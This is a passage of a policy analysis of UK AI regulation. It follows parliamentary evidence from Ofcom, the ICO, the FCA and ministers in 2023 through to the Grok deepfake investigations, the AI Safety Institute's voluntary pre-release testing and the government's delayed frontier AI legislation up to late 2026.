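Fletcher worried that a company could blame the black box when something went wrong and say it hadn't known. Dawes replied that the company would have to explain why it hadn't known (Q555). Ofcom planned to start from the harm and work backwards. If teenagers were seeing material about self-harm, its staff would ask what the recommendation algorithm was for, what data it used and what it produced. Ofcom could also require an audit of the algorithm.

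The ICO tries to get involved before organisations use a risky system. It expects them to write a data protection impact assessment first, and it can demand to see it. Edwards wanted close scrutiny when organisations buy such systems, because sellers tend to exaggerate the benefits and play down the risks (Q608).

The FCA leaves more to the firms. It expects a second team to check each model and a named manager to take responsibility for it. If necessary, it can ask for a report from an independent expert, but it does not audit firms' models itself (Q641). Rusu, who had built AI models at a financial technology company, thought they were less of a black box than people assume. A lender controls what data goes into a credit model, and statistical techniques can show which variables mattered most to the result (Q640). This is fair for a credit model, but a language model may have billions of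 internal values, and researchers can explain only parts of what happens inside it.

Dawes said that Ofcom would focus on outcomes rather than inputs such as training data (Q569). Butler objected to judging outcomes, because by then the harm has already happened (Q597). She gave the example of facial recognition, which is worse at identifying black people. Dawes said she completely agreed, and that companies had put new features into their services without proper testing (Q599). She expected the Act's compulsory risk assessments to make companies test earlier. Edwards later told Butler that he knew of no one in the UK whom the police had detained after a false match. Butler said she was "flabbergasted", since the committee's own evidence had raised the problem (Q651).

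Later evidence has supported Butler's objection. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a November 2025 Home Office report on the algorithm that searches the police national database. The report found that the algorithm produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9%. She said police had used live facial recognition since 2016 and the government was only now looking into regulating it. None of the three regulators at that hearing could refuse approval to an AI product before its launch.

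Shortly before the October hearing, the ICO had issued a provisional notice against Snapchat over its chatbot, because it thought the company had not properly identified the risks to children (Q652). The ICO got Snapchat to produce a fuller risk assessment and closed the case in May 2024, but by then the chatbot had been available for over a year.

### Who belongs to the DRCF

Katherine Holden of techUK had suggested expanding the DRCF to coordinate AI regulation. Clark asked who had chosen its members (Q625). Jones said that the ICO, the CMA and Ofcom had set it up and later invited the FCA. Clark thought it "rather eccentric" that the country's main forum for regulators should be a "private members club by invitation and veto" (Q627). He asked why it did not include the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, when healthcare was one of the most promising uses of AI.

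Jones replied that any regulator could apply to join the DRCF, but none had. She said a new member would need enough in common with all four existing members to justify the effort of coordinating with it. Edwards added that the ICO could work with the medicines regulator directly, and that a forum of every relevant regulator would be unwieldy. Clark called this a Catch-22, because the government was relying on existing regulators to coordinate but most of them did not belong to the DRCF (Q635). Edwards answered that AI policy was only part of what the DRCF coordinated. Jones then said that, as she understood the white paper, the government would take on the central functions itself (Q636).

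This is a reasonable defence of the DRCF, but it leaves DSIT to solve Clark's problem. The DRCF still had four members in February 2026, and Breeze thought that was about right. The EHRC had joined it for one project on fairness in AI.

The regulators also had little part in the government's work on frontier AI. The hearing took place a week before the AI Safety Summit. Of the heads of the five bodies at the hearing, only Ofcom's, Dawes, had been invited to the summit, and Dawes could not attend. Hayter and Jones explained that the summit was about frontier risks, which were mostly outside their work. Breeze later said Ofcom valued its contact with the AI Security Institute because Ofcom has no powers over model development.

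### Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and share them on his social network X. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In 2023 Dawes had used chatbots as an example of what the new Act would cover. She said a platform that added one would have to assess the risks and share its assessment with Ofcom (Q553). That was true of Grok on X, but xAI also offers Grok as a separate service. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service.

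The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside it altogether if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is within scope, the Act may not cover everything it produces. Parliament had avoided naming any technology, as Dawes recommended, but had written the Act around the kinds of service it knew, so a new kind of product could fall outside it.

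In March, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI. They proposed a power for the Secretary of State to bring the missing services into scope, and the power became law in the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) adds that companies now have 48 hours after a report to remove intimate images shared without consent. Dawes had said that a new harm would need a new law, and Parliament passed this one in under four months, partly because a suitable bill was already before it. Ministers still had to write the detailed rules for chatbots.

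Edwards's confidence in data protection law seems more justified after the ICO's response to Grok. On 3 February the ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering how the companies developed Grok as well as how they deployed it. It could do this because its powers depend on the use of personal data, whatever the kind of service.

Ofcom's case against X has moved slowly even though the Act plainly applies. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts run by its own researchers. Ofcom found from its evidence that some accounts could see pornography without an age check under certain conditions, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows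 that after nine months Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not reached even a provisional decision.

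## What officials and the Secretary of State said about testing models and passing a law

None of the regulators who gave evidence was responsible for checking new AI models for dangers before their release. The government planned to do this itself, with the companies' consent, and to leave legislation for later. Matt Clifford and Emran Mian defended that plan on 8 November 2023, six days after the AI Safety Summit. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, and Sarah Munby, her most senior official, defended it again on 13 December.

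### Why the state should test models

According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, Clifford, who invests in technology start-ups, said OpenAI had finished building GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022. It then spent six months testing the model, mostly with its own staff. He thought this was responsible but limited in two ways (Q659). In his view, companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and OpenAI could take six months only because it had no serious rival at the time. A company with competitors close behind would have to go without customers for the model while it tested.

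He also expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Neither the developers nor the government could predict what such models would be able to do (Q655).

Mian said, using the Prime Minister's phrase, that companies should not be "marking their own homework" (Q667). He added that evaluating models was a young science, which is when public money helps most.

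The point about security threats seems right, because hiring biologists doesn't give a company access to secret intelligence about what terrorists are trying to do. The point about commercial pressure is also right, but government tests take time too. A company tempted to cut its own testing short has the same reason to skip the government's, so a voluntary scheme is likely to be weakest when competition is most intense.

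### What the nine companies agreed

Nine developers attended a session on the summit's second day, and Clifford said all of them agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release (Q699). The governments were those of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Seven of the developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government added Mistral, a French company that favours open source, and Elon Musk's xAI, which Clifford called X.

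Dawn Butler asked how much access the companies had promised. Clifford said they had promised whatever access this testing required, but the agreement was non-binding and in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow" (Q687). He believed they had entered into it in good faith. The government published the outcome as a statement by the session's chair.

The institute was not asking for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. Clifford said governments should test a model in the form the public would get. If people will use it through a chatbot, testers need only the chatbot, but if the developer plans to release the whole model, they need the whole model (Q664). Testing this way is sensible for ordinary misuse, but the government learns less about what a thief could do with a stolen copy, since someone who has the weights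 can often train the safeguards away.

Aaron Bell was concerned that China had not joined the testing agreement. Clifford replied that the government had never meant to invite China to that session, because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and western companies had none inside it (Q660). That separation has not lasted, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights could become widely embedded in the economy.

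### The institute and its chair

Mian said the AI Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding it at this level until the end of the decade (Q669). When Butler asked whether the institute was ready, Mian said that in many ways it was "fully up and running", but then said he would not call it fully operational (Q670–671). In one demonstration its staff produced for the summit, a model gave less ambitious advice to people whose messages suggested that they were working class (Q688). By December the institute had evaluated some existing models but none of the next generation, which were not ready (Q783).

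Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, asked about conflicts of interest, particularly those of Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the institute. Donelan repeated a saying that everyone who truly understands frontier AI would fit into one train carriage, so anyone worth appointing was bound to have some conflicts (Q784). Munby had gone through Hogarth's investments line by line. Hogarth, who was unpaid, had agreed to give up every holding related to the institute's work, at its value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from what he learned.

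Munby would not promise to publish any details, and said that a running account of the sales could move markets. Long Bailey concluded that the committee would have to take Munby's word for it, and Munby agreed that this was how the process usually worked in government (Q787). Her precautions sound thorough, but relying on her word fits poorly with the department's reason for founding the institute, which was to stop people from assessing their own work.

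### Whether the companies kept the agreement

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to their new models before release, and that Google DeepMind had given it some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. The committee therefore wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons. No such list appears to have been published.

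Access had improved by late 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart published the results of tests they had run before release on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But in the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. Google had called the first release experimental, but that label makes little difference if the public can use the model. Testing after release can still lead to repairs, but it can't do what Clifford had described.

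The agreement was still fragile in autumn 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had spent recent weeks working with the companies and the United States to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026). He confirmed that the institute, which now has more than 100 technical specialists, was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not explicitly say that those evaluations had begun before release.

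The institute has become a serious testing body, and companies have often cooperated with it. Donelan had told the MPs that the government had "managed to secure that landmark agreement", but three years later a minister was still negotiating to keep it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety.

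### Donelan's case for waiting

Greg Clark opened the December hearing by asking whether there would be an AI bill in that session of Parliament. Donelan said no. Her reasons, which she gave over several answers in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript (Q756–762), fit together like this:

1. No country fully understood the risks, and Parliament would need to understand them to legislate well.
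2. A British law takes about a year to pass.
3. The next models were due within six months, so a law would miss them.
4. A rushed law could stifle innovation, as some EU countries feared the AI Act would.
5. The institute could start testing straight away, while its EU equivalent would need two or three years to become fully functional.

She did not oppose legislation in principle, and said that every country would have to legislate eventually.

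The fifth point is fairly sound, since the EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models were due to start only in August 2026. The second and third points are good reasons to do something faster than passing a law, but not to put off starting one. If a bill takes a year and more powerful models keep coming, waiting means that more of them will be released before the law takes effect. The first point is the strongest. In 2023 it would have been hard to define which capabilities should stop a release, and a bad definition might have lasted for years.

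Clark then turned to a much smaller measure, the due-regard duty that DSIT had expected to introduce. He asked how a one-clause bill creating it would stifle innovation (Q758). Donelan said that regulators had to follow the law anyway and that the principles were only a starting point. When Clark tried again, she said it would be "very peculiar" for a government to pass a one-clause bill on just that aspect of AI (Q760). Clark pointed out that her own department had picked that aspect.

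She never explained how the duty would harm innovation, and it's difficult to see how it could, because it would have asked regulators to consider principles they already said they supported. A better answer would have been that DSIT had kept the option of dropping the duty. Clark had the stronger argument, but little was at stake because, as Melanie Dawes had told him in October, the duty would not have given any regulator a new power.

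Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, was pleased that there was no bill (Q781). He said everyone was calling for legislation, but nobody could tell him what it should contain. This is a fair complaint about frontier AI and supports Donelan's first point, but it is weaker against the committee's own proposal, which was specific. Metcalfe also asked whether waiting would give the EU and the United States an advantage, and Donelan said Britain was leading.

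Clark had put the opposite view to Mian in November, when he contrasted Britain's plans with a detailed executive order that President Biden had just signed (Q707–714). The order set deadlines for government agencies, and Clark thought Britain was already behind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so being behind it did Britain little harm. This supports Donelan's caution, or perhaps the case for passing laws instead of issuing executive orders.

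### A gap analysis with no end

Mian's more practical reason for not legislating was that DSIT had "not yet seen evidence that regulators lack the powers" to deal with AI's harms (Q722). Clark replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if AI had changed so much and no regulator's powers needed adjusting (Q737). Mian answered that Parliament had already been updating the law through the Online Safety Act and the bills on digital markets and data. Clark thought this proved his point, because the other regulators had no bill going through Parliament.

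But two weeks earlier, Will Hayter of the CMA had told the MPs about a gap when Butler pressed him. Mian had also been unable to tell Clark whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes (Q734).

In December Graham Stringer asked whether DSIT had begun the gap analysis. Donelan said it was happening all the time, though not as formally as the MPs had in mind (Q776), and that a single analysis might be out of date within months. Munby called it "a continuous process" and said officials were systematically asking all the regulators about their powers and capabilities. She said some regulators had first thought they needed a new power but changed their minds as they learned more, and that most of the questions were about guidance on existing duties (Q778).

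Clark, thinking of the pandemic, wanted the results shared and kept up to date. Munby said that might become appropriate at some point. Her account of the work is believable, and a hurried list of missing powers could well have been wrong. But a continuous review can still be published in dated editions. Without a published edition, MPs could not tell whether the review was a systematic search that had found little or a series of friendly conversations.

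### Influence and open source

Stringer told Donelan that academics at Harvard worried that technology companies were led by a few very clever libertarians with little regard for democracy. Donelan rejected this. She said company leaders had told her they were uneasy about the lack of democratic control, and had shown it by agreeing to testing and by publishing their safety policies when she asked (Q799). Clark quoted Mandy Rice-Davies, a witness in a 1963 scandal, to suggest that the companies would say that anyway (Q803). He was worried that established companies would welcome rules that kept newcomers out.

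Donelan said the summit had included businesses with as few as five employees, and that the government was not "pulling up the drawbridge". Clifford had made a better argument in November, that small firms do not build frontier models, so testing puts the burden on a few very large companies and lets everyone else build on models that somebody has checked (Q744). This answers Clark's worry about newcomers well, at least while frontier models remain so expensive. It doesn't address the possibility that large companies offer voluntary commitments to delay binding ones. Donelan treated their cooperation as proof of good intentions, but a company hoping to avoid a law would also have cooperated.

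Clark also pointed out that the largest companies had many more people trying to influence DSIT than DSIT had to respond to them (Q805). Munby had said that about 120 officials worked in DSIT's dedicated AI teams. Donelan answered that the department had hired people from civil society and small firms, and that ministers were careful about how they divided their time.

The companies disagreed about open source, so the government could not simply follow them. Hayter told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 25 October 2023 that open models help competition because new firms can build on them without a huge investment. He accepted that there were safety worries and left the government to weigh them against the benefits to competition (*Governance of artificial intelligence*, Q600–601). Clifford said that supporters want anyone to be able to inspect and adapt powerful systems,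 which a few American companies would otherwise control. Opponents, he said, call open release "irreversible proliferation" because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded (Q666).

Donelan thought the debate about open release was too binary. The more dangerous a model's capabilities, the more she would worry about releasing it openly (Q806). This is the most useful of the three answers, and the EU took a similar approach, with lighter duties for open models unless they pose a systemic risk. But the approach works only if someone measures a model's capabilities before release and can stop the release if they look too dangerous. The institute had no such power in 2023. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the British system.

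### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

By December, after the faked recording of Keir Starmer, the MPs were worried about the coming general election. Chris Clarkson, a Conservative, asked whether the Electoral Commission needed more powers. Donelan said that AI amplified an old risk, that the Security Minister's taskforce was looking at the law, and that her department was seeking an agreement with social media companies (Q808). She mentioned watermarks and detection software but admitted that neither was a "silver bullet". Katherine Fletcher asked for a trial at the local elections in May but got no commitment. Clark then asked whether protections would be in place for the general election. Donelan answered "Absolutely, yes" and said she expected "robust mechanisms" by then (Q822).

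The measures that followed were mostly voluntary. In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. The Electoral Commission gained no power over deepfakes. Clifford had assumed in November 2023 that it could already step in if someone faked a picture of Clark (Q740), but it oversees campaign spending and the labelling of campaign material, not whether the material is true.

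Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the campaign for the 4 July election and found no evidence that they had changed the result. The BBC found a group of users on X spreading faked clips of politicians, including one in which the Labour candidate Wes Streeting seemed to insult a colleague. Donelan was right not to panic, but the election provides little evidence that her mechanisms work. Labour won by a very large margin, so a handful of fakes would have had to be extraordinarily persuasive to change the result. In a close election the country would be relying on the platforms' goodwill, as it was in 2023.

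### The promised law

In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, DSIT accepted that the few companies building the most capable systems would probably need binding rules eventually. In its final report in May, the committee tried to clarify when that would be. It asked the government to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power behind it, and to report to Parliament every quarter.

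Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim but named no bill. That November Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, said he would legislate within a year to make the testing agreements binding. Ministers then delayed the bill, reportedly at first to align with the Trump administration and later to prepare a broader one.

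A bill in December 2023 might not have done better. Donelan estimated that it would have taken until the end of 2024 to pass, and the election would probably have stopped it, as it stopped the data bill. A one-clause bill would have had a better chance of passing.

In autumn 2026 the government sounded readier to act. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October he had promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

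A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and later regulations would set the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Even on that reading, the amendment adds to a cyber-security bill and falls well short of the law Labour promised. In November the business committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and recommended one with powers over access to models.

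On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, he mainly feared that Britain would lose access to frontier models. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. In the same week the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

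Donelan wanted the government to understand the risks before passing a law, and voluntary testing was how it would learn about them. Reynolds worries instead that a law would drive away the companies whose models Britain wants to use and test, and learning more about the risks would not remove that worry. The worry has some basis, because Britain is a modest market and most of the developers are American. According to Constantin, Byrne's answer is that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The companies would then have to decide whether British customers are worth the wait for a test, which no government has so far made them do.
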